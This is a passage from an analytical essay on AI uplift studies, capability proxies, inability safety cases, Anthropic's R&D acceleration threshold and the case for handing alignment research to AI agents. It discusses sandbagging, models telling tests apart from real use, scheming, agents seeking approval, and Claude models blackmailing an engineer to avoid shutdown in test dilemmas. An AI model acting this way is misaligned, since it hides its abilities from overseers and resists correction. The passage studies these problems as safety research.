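The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Someone who inferred from those scores that the models would speed up expert developers would have been wrong, because the models slowed them down. But the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would also slow people down.

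Later models probably did not slow developers down. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

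METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people using different AI models on the same task. In a pilot published in November, participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is substantial evidence that a newer model can help people more with real technical work. But it comes from one task with a clear measure of success, and because every participant had an AI model, it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

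Records of ordinary work give higher and less certain figures. METR (2026) analysed how seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they finished the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because people tend to give an agent the tasks it is good at, including some they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

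Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, and the maintainers' rejections give some reason to doubt that a line of code is still worth as much.

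### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Developers' safety policies apply the same kind of inference to dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a major cyberattack. Evaluators test for these abilities with proxy tasks. If a system succeeds at a demanding proxy, the developer may treat the danger as real and add precautions, which is called *ruling in*. If the system fails at an easier task that the dangerous ability requires, the developer may conclude that the danger is absent, which is called *ruling out*.

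The table shows the four possible outcomes when a developer follows the result of the proxy.

| | System has the dangerous ability | System lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy, so the developer adds precautions | Precautions reduce a real danger | False alarm: needless expense, delay and restrictions on users |
| Fails the proxy, so the developer does without them | Missed danger: possibly severe and irreversible harm | No needless precautions |

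To conclude from a pass that a system has a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs evidence that systems without the ability seldom pass. Concluding from a failure that the system lacks the ability requires evidence that systems with it seldom fail. One test rarely supports both conclusions. Suppose a system has a 10% prior probability of having the dangerous ability. On an easy proxy, 95% of systems with the ability pass, but so do 50% of those without it. Failing lowers the probability to 1.1%, while passing raises it only to 17%. On a hard proxy, 40% of systems with the ability pass, compared with 1% of those without it. Passing now raises the probability to 82%, but failing lowers it only to 6%.

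How much evidence is enough depends on how the burden of precautions compares with the harm they would prevent. If precautions impose a burden C and would prevent a harm H, they are worth adding when the probability of the dangerous ability is above C/H. If the harm is 100 times the burden, the threshold is 1%. An agent's passing the easy proxy is then ample reason for precautions, even though the agent probably lacks the dangerous ability. Failing the hard proxy is no reason to skip them, and even failing the easy one leaves the probability slightly above 1%. If the precaution were as burdensome as a long halt to training, the threshold might be 10%, and failing either proxy would be enough reason to skip the precaution.

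A modest correlation between a proxy and a dangerous ability can therefore justify caution after a success without justifying confidence after a failure.

### Arguments from inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of posing an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first identifies the ways the model could lead to serious harm. For each one, the developer chooses proxy tasks, specifies how to test the model on them, and uses the results to support the claim that the model lacks the ability needed for that harm.

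Such an argument holds only if all four of its steps are right: the list of harms is complete, the proxies are suitable, the testing was thorough and the results are correct. If the steps are independent, a reviewer who is 95% confident in each should be only about 81% confident in the whole argument. If a step is wrong, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

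A developer can use a system's failure on a proxy task to rule out a dangerous task if every way of doing the dangerous task includes the proxy as a step. Performance on the two tasks doesn't need to be correlated. But an AI system may find a way to do the dangerous task without that step, or a person may do the step instead. The developer therefore has to consider what a person and the system could do together.

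It has also become harder to find relevant cyber tasks that leading models fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 81% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed software flaws, even after Moonshot removed security material from the model's training. The developer of a model that strong would have to rely mainly on safeguards.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used an inability argument to claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It cited a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided almost no evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as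 a negative answer. More seriously, the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it, in which case the danger might not require full automation.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field since its release. The lack of reports can reassure people about a model already in use, but a developer cannot have this evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

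The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks, gives a more recent example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the September card estimated a speed-up in AI development of at least 1.5 times. This estimate can support the claim that the speed-up is at least 1.5 times, but it can't rule out a speed-up of 2 because it sets no upper limit.

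Inability arguments can also stop holding as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so evaluators have less warning when an old argument no longer holds.

### A failure among successes

Failing a test is evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability only if the system was trying and had suitable prompts and tools. Its results on related tasks can help check this. In Zhu's leaderboard data, a model's average on other benchmarks predicted its score on a work benchmark with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose a hacking test is equally predictable, and a model scores 1.5 standard deviations below the predicted score. That gap is more than three times the typical error. If the errors were normally distributed, a gap that large would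 happen by chance in fewer than one model in 1,000.

The model may really lack the skill, perhaps because its developer removed the relevant training data. But the test may be broken or require an unfamiliar format, or the model's safeguards may make it refuse. The evaluators may have elicited its abilities poorly. The model may also have recognised the test and performed badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

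Even a small chance of these other explanations can undermine a claim of safety. Suppose a model's success on related tasks suggests an 80% chance that it has a dangerous ability, but it then fails a test for that ability. A model with the ability would fail 2% of the time if it showed its full ability, and a model without it would always fail. If the evaluator is certain that the test measures full ability, the failure lowers the probability from 80% to 7%. If there is a 10% chance that the test went wrong in a way that makes a capable model fail, the failure lowers it only to 32%.

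An evaluator can reduce that 10% by checking transcripts for refusals, improving the tools, allowing more attempts, or briefly training the model on similar tasks. If a little training improves results a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already. If thorough efforts change nothing, the model more likely lacks the ability, though some of these efforts might also fail on a model that is deliberately hiding it.

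Evaluators may also need information that only the developer has. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, but expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that investigator agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. This is a concern because a model needs some such skill to underperform selectively, though having the skill does not mean that the model uses it that way.

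### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed attempt to judge whether AI can speed up AI research examined the research itself instead of a proxy task. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

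METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Another is that Anthropic's models are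 less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's inference differs from inferring research ability from a proof. A proof is only one product of an agent, and producing it doesn't require many of the things researchers do. The rate at which a company's models improve depends on everything its researchers do, including the fuzzy work of deciding which experiments to run, so an AI system that helped only with an unimportant part of the research would barely change it.

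But other things, such as more computing power or more staff, could also have raised the rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate would have been 1.18 without AI. AI would then have multiplied the rate by about 1.6, somewhat less than the full 1.9.

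Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Its judgement still deserves weight because it saw the data.

The index also measures improvement on tasks with clear answers. As Lorica notes, much of the evidence concerns such tasks, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to messier work. Developers might be improving their models twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but at the old pace on messier ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly, without mentioning that it concerned tasks with clear answers.

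### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The argument has three steps. First, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that power, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose that computing power used to grow at rate c and software efficiency at rate s. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, multiplying total progress by m requires software progress to speed up by a factor of

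m + (m − 1)c/s

For a doubling, this is 3 if the two used to contribute equally and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration.

Second, software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up output 2 to 3 times therefore requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Third, improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that labour must speed up roughly 10 times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

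The agreement between these two numbers is weaker support than it looks. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports can be badly wrong. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to its assumptions, as Cotra acknowledges. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers, the first two steps give a factor of only about 3. If labour matters twice as much as computing power for experiments, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3 to 5.

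Whether the true factor is 3 or 10 affects what we can infer about AI's abilities. By Amdahl's law, researchers can become three times as fast if AI does two thirds of their old work almost instantly. To become ten times as fast, they need it to do 90%. The crisp parts of research, such as writing and debugging code, could plausibly make up two thirds of the work. They are less likely to make up 90%, so a tenfold speed-up would be evidence that AI also does some of the fuzzy work well. This assumes that researchers still need the same mix of work as before, but a company that can produce code with little effort might instead run many more experiments.

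### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

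Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

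No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and well above the threshold. With evidence this imprecise, the outcome depends on whether the developer must show that the threshold has been crossed or that it has not. There is a good case for requiring the developer to show that it has not, because the threshold exists to trigger precautions and a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm.

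In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, Anthropic can conclude from a forecast that the danger is present, before anyone has measured a doubling.

In its May review, METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because of evidence that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. METR's November assessment implies that this kind of argument will not hold for long. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a gap between their abilities and dangerous ones that would once have taken two years to close will take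 one. Once the gap closes, a claim of low risk would have to rest on safeguards or on evidence that the models can be trusted.

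## The argument for trusting AI with alignment research

Evidence that people can trust a powerful model would have to come largely from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI companies plan to have agents do a growing share of that research. The plan depends on an inference much like the one from proofs to research skill:

1. Agents succeed at the parts of alignment research that people can check.
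2. Agents that succeed at those parts tend to be good at the parts that people cannot check.
3. People can therefore trust agents with the parts that they cannot check.

The first step already holds for much everyday work. According to *Alignment is not solved*, people wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, but over the year Claude took over almost all of it and became able to run standard evaluations mostly by itself. Anthropic has also had Claude autonomously train other models to score better on public benchmarks that test for failures such as deception and flattery.

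The second step is a claim about correlation. The third also depends on motive, because an agent that could do good research might not do it.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, researchers try to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science is harder to score, but experiments and mathematics expose its mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith would not call relativity conceptual research, even though it took a great conceptual leap, because physicists could test its predictions. Alignment research contains all three kinds of work, and Carlsmith worries most about automating the conceptual kind.

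The final judgement, that a new model is safe enough to use, is the hardest to check. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call this an overall safety assessment, and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If agents get the assessment wrong, their developer may release a dangerous model, which may then help assess its own successor.

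### When handing over might be the safer choice

People also make mistakes, leak secrets and tell their managers what they want to hear. Once agents produce more research in a day than people can read in a month, human approval may be only a formality. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, therefore sets a comparative standard. Agents can be wrong about some things, but they have to reach better conclusions than people would without them and be at least as honest about what they find.

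Clymer was answering an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, who argue that people who can't tell good alignment research from bad will train AI to repeat their own mistakes. Clymer proposes grading how agents reason instead of whether their conclusions sound right. Graders would look at whether an agent identified the main uncertainties and how it changed its mind in response to evidence. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers could train several agents in slightly different ways, let them debate, and then ask them whether to release a model.

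This would reduce one kind of bias, but it assumes that graders recognise good reasoning even on subjects where they would misjudge the conclusion. An agent could also learn to look open-minded without being so. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if agents care mainly about approval, and that developers would first need research good enough to rule this out.

The comparative standard also depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% with continued human oversight and 20% with handing over. Handing over is the better of these two, but slowing down for several years might lower the chance to 5%. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes handing over as probably the best strategy for a developer with no way to gain time, but describes having more time as highly preferable.

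Redwood Research also says that the agents would need general research skill and would have to do well at messy conceptual work, anticipate safety problems, and make good strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. A reasonable target is to match the best human experts at all of this. Success at proofs or programming is direct evidence of only a small part of these abilities. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve the abilities they can measure, so the others may lag.

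The agents would not have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to improve themselves and their successors. If the first agents were good enough, each generation might be more trustworthy than the last. Redwood Research suggests that such agents would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks, given something like a month's lead over outside dangers. But this estimate assumes that the first agents are good enough, which is what proponents have to show. If they were not quite good enough at judging their successors, the same process could make each generation worse.

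For this reason, Redwood Research would hand the research over to agents only a little more capable than the task requires. Weaker agents are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, and they would already work much faster than people. The handover can also be gradual, with agents taking on some tasks while people keep others. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes automating the research from giving up human supervision, since people could keep evaluating the work and step in when they found a problem.

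### Using experiments to automate conceptual work

In Carlsmith's version of the argument, developers would move from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones in stages. They would first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments catch many mistakes. They would then use a great deal of that research to learn how to supervise agents doing conceptual work.

Supervisors can judge either a piece of work or the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent it. The same alibi from a far cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence. When people can no longer judge an agent's work directly, they have to rely more on what they know about the agent.

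Experiments can improve both kinds of judgement. To test whether debate helps people judge difficult work, researchers can take a question with a known answer, have one AI argue for that answer and another argue against it, and see whether someone who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. To learn about the agent itself, they can sort problems into three levels of difficulty, with people able to judge only the first two. They train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on the third.

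However, the graders are right at both difficulty levels, so the experiment measures how performance changes as problems get harder but leaves out the most important change, which is that graders start rewarding wrong answers. Researchers can imitate that change by deliberately using poor graders during training and good ones afterwards. Redwood Research proposes varying the quality of supervision and the length of the tasks in this way, then plotting how well the agents behave on harder and longer work. Ideally the curve would show whether they'd still behave well on work nobody can check, though Redwood Research doubts the results will be that clear.

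Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a good automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But deciding whether it is safe to use would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

### Three links between practice and the real task

Bowkis and colleagues examine what would have to be true for training on an easier task to produce good work on one that people cannot judge. They identify three conditions:

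- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
- This link still holds when the agent moves from training to real use.
- The agent's performance also survives that move.

In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests give a high score to any model that sounds sincere, the agent could predict every result correctly by learning what sounds sincere, and its perfect record would not reveal the mistake.

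Measuring how well success on a proxy task predicts success at alignment research requires scores on both, and nobody has trustworthy scores for alignment research. Human approval is a poor substitute. Suppose proxy scores correlate 0.9 with approval, and approval correlates 0.5 with being right. The correlation between proxy scores and being right could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the second and third conditions because developers can keep training an agent on the work it does in real use. But this helps only if someone can score that work, so it offers little reassurance about an agent that writes safety assessments, which are hard to score.

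*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Institute's alignment team, explains why research on making AI more capable is easier to test than alignment research. A company can let an AI manage a pretend investment account, then a real one, and see how much money it makes. The value of a research idea is hard to judge in advance, but a good idea for improving a model eventually raises its benchmark scores. The equivalent direct test in alignment would be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Safer tests exist, but they may not measure what matters, just as a drug that works in a petri dish may not work in a patient.

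How much this matters depends partly on how much capability increases between models. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, what researchers learn from one will mostly apply to the next, but after a large jump, an agent's record with weaker models will be a poor guide to how well it can assess the new one.

Some people expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will give them good judgement on all tasks. They point out that models already write well, even though writing quality has no precise test. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so developers could train models on it with reliable feedback. The transfer experiments don't settle the question, because transfer to open-ended tasks was partial and researchers tested only work that someone could score.

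### Errors that survive review

Science has usually corrected its mistakes by building on earlier work and noticing when something failed. In alignment, the failure that exposes a mistake might be a catastrophe, so reviewers have to find more of the errors beforehand. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's, even if no agent is trying to deceive. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to the judges, so the errors that remain are the ones they miss.

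Suppose that 20% of an agent's papers contain a serious error and that reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Reviewers then reject 16% of the papers, and about 5% of the papers that pass are wrong. Now suppose that more training halves the number of papers with errors, but reviewers catch only 20% of the errors that remain. They reject only 2% of the papers, and about 8% of the papers that pass are wrong. The reviewers' approval is now weaker evidence that a paper is correct, even though fewer of the agent's papers contain errors.

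Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might alert a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. Later, agents may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

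Even a set of correct papers can support a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of scheming, and agents write ten papers, each reporting a different test of it. A scheming model passes each test half the time, and a model that is not scheming always passes. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every model passes. Ten passes then leave a 2.5% chance of scheming, a hundred times as high. More tests based on the same theory could not bring it below 2.4%.

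Papers by AI agents may be linked by more than a shared theory, since copies of one model have the same training and reviewers have biases in common. A group of papers can be linked even though every pair looks independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, you can't infer any of these three facts from just one of the others, but you can infer it from both. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

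If an agent picked a few key papers for people to study, those people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check this smaller set more carefully, but it would still contain any mistake that the original papers shared.

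### What a supply of proofs could contribute

Some alignment research is mathematical. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to define precisely what it means for a system to have goals, hold beliefs or accept correction, and to prove what follows from those definitions. An AI that is good at proving theorems would help directly with this work, and a proof checker would let people use its results without trusting the AI.

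The case for trusting AI with alignment research is that guarantees matter more for safety than for capability. Developers can make a model more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, without understanding why, but a method for controlling a superintelligent system might have to work the first time. If proofs become easy to produce, guarantees become easier to provide.

Proofs that take little time or effort could also help people find better definitions. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as accepting shutdown if it never makes people less likely to press the off switch. A prover might show that an agent can satisfy this definition and still cut the wire behind the switch. The researcher would know within minutes that the definition was wrong, and could try another.

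But the prover would not have chosen the definition, and its theorem would not have shown that cutting the wire matters. Someone had to recognise that as a failure. Someone also has to judge whether a theorem applies to a real neural network, which may not satisfy its assumptions. For example, a proof that an ideal reasoner would accept shutdown does not show that a model that reasons differently would. These judgements are fuzzy, and mathematicians likewise doubt that models that are good at proving theorems are good at choosing concepts.

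Most alignment problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, do not yet have a precise statement whose proof would settle them. Some, such as how to break a neural network into understandable parts, may be close to having one. Others, such as whether people with different moral views would agree after enough reflection, are much further away. Until more of them do, a prover that could settle any precise question would leave much of alignment research undone.

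Advocates of theory hope that AI will become superhuman at mathematics well before it can automate AI research, leaving time to use its proofs. That time may be short, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are already improving twice as fast as before. Theory can also speed up capabilities, since a better understanding of how networks learn could lead to better ways of training them.

### An able agent with other aims

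An agent with excellent research judgement might still produce bad research. It might not apply itself fully, might write what its supervisors want to hear, or might be pursuing a different goal. A high correlation between two abilities does not rule out any of these.

One hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, ordinary training can get a model to do any task that it is able to do and that people can check. This would hold even if the model preferred not to do the task, because training reinforces whatever leads to success. For example, people who couldn't break into a computer themselves could train a model to do it if they could tell when it had succeeded. The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Training needs some successes to reinforce, and a model that deliberately failed every time would provide none. The model might avoid doing this if it couldn't tell which tasks people already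 knew how to do, because they could train it on examples of how to do those tasks.

If the hypothesis is true, developers could get a lot of useful work, such as finding security flaws, even from a model with bad aims. But the hypothesis covers only checkable tasks, so it cannot support the third step of the argument. It also makes success on checkable tasks weaker evidence of good motives. If training makes every able model succeed at these tasks, a model that wants to do honest research and one that only wants approval will have the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that an agent only wanted approval should still think so after a thousand successes.

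A reader of Clymer's essay similarly objected that agents trained to look well behaved will all look well behaved, and that many of them may have no settled aims. Clymer answered that people's aims are also muddled, yet human institutions often correct themselves over time. The reader replied that we know how people change, such as by giving up a career or having a midlife crisis, but have little experience of how an AI's aims might shift. The reader's argument is stronger, because our long experience of people is much of what makes a person's record a good guide to later behaviour.

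Bowkis et al. and Redwood Research mostly set aside the possibility that an agent is scheming, but they still find it hard to establish that its work is good on tasks whose results can't be checked. A developer would therefore need separate evidence about the agent's ability and its motives.

### How far alignment training generalises

Alignment training is meant to produce good motives, but people can observe its effects only in the situations they test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how far those effects spread. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

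Training the model first on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. The model learned from giving advice and then behaved better when it had to act. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment than the models trained on near copies of the test. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

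This is some of the best evidence for the hand-over argument, because good behaviour carried over to situations unlike those in training. But two models can do equally well on a test and behave differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near copies of the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A near-perfect score on the dilemmas was therefore weak evidence of generally good behaviour unless one knew how the model had achieved it.

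Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing how they were supposed to behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. An evaluator who knew only about the later training could not have predicted the difference.

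Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Blackmail is also easy to recognise, and none of these experiments measured whether a model does its best on conceptual research when nobody could tell if it didn't.

### Tests that could measure the missing correlation

Researchers can measure part of the missing correlation with tasks whose answers they know but the agent and its supervisors do not. Finished research can supply such tasks. If a result appeared after a model's training data ended, researchers can give the model what people knew beforehand and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project and comparing how the agents continue it with what the original team did.

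The newest models can be tested on the fewest such results, because their training data ends most recently. Older models can be tested on more, but their scores may not apply to the newest ones. The test could also score good judgement as bad, since an agent might choose a promising direction that the original researchers never tried. Redwood Research proposes using unpublished work, such as conceptual research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from AI. Models are less likely to have seen this research, which also resembles the work that is hardest to check.

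A second kind of test uses tasks that only experts can judge. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to recover them with the model's help. If the physicists accept the model's mistakes, string theorists can see that the method of supervision has failed. But success would show only that the method closes the gap between those physicists and string theorists. The gap between the best experts and the truth may be different in kind, especially in philosophy, where experts disagree.

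Researchers can also plant errors. One team has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. Even if the second team found all 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones left by training on human approval.

Forecasting is the most developed test of judgement under uncertainty, because predictions are scored against what happens rather than by a grader's opinion. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that bots enter alongside people, a bot using the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. It was 33rd among the 54 most active entrants too, so most of those it beat had answered relatively few questions. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, are a more demanding comparison. Language models still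 trailed them in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that the best models had probably caught up.

This is good evidence that AI can weigh incomplete and conflicting information about as well as the best people. The models' weakness at some conceptual work therefore doesn't show that they lack judgement altogether. But choosing a research direction also involves deciding what to ask, whereas forecasters receive precisely worded questions, and the answers often come within months. In a Metaculus tournament for bots in spring 2026, for example, a typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter.

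Forecasting scores are also insensitive to small errors about rare disasters. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events that have a 3% chance scores only 0.0004 worse per question, on average, than one who gives the correct 3%. In a safety assessment, the same error would understate the risk of catastrophe by a factor of three. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on sets of related events, which would show whether the agents can combine correlated evidence, the most important skill for a safety assessment.

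The inference also depends on how the model was trained. Redwood Research suggests giving ample resources to a model that was never trained in forecasting and asking it to forecast as well as it can. To do well, the model would have to work out for itself how to become a good forecaster, perhaps by training a copy of itself. Success would then be evidence of initiative and effort as well as skill. A model trained directly on forecasting questions could do just as well without initiative or effort.

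Researchers could estimate the correlation by scoring many models on both checkable research tasks and tests like these. The models would need to be about the same age, because general progress could otherwise produce a correlation on its own. If 20 models showed a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 models, it would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, but there may never be 100 leading models from the same few months.

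Short tests also don't show how agents perform over the length of a real research project. Redwood Research points out that a developer planning to rely on agents for five months could first give them a one-month trial. At 50 times human speed, the agents would do about four years' worth of human work in that month, and the real job would be only five times as long. But when conceptual work takes as long to check as to do, people might need years to decide whether the agents had passed.
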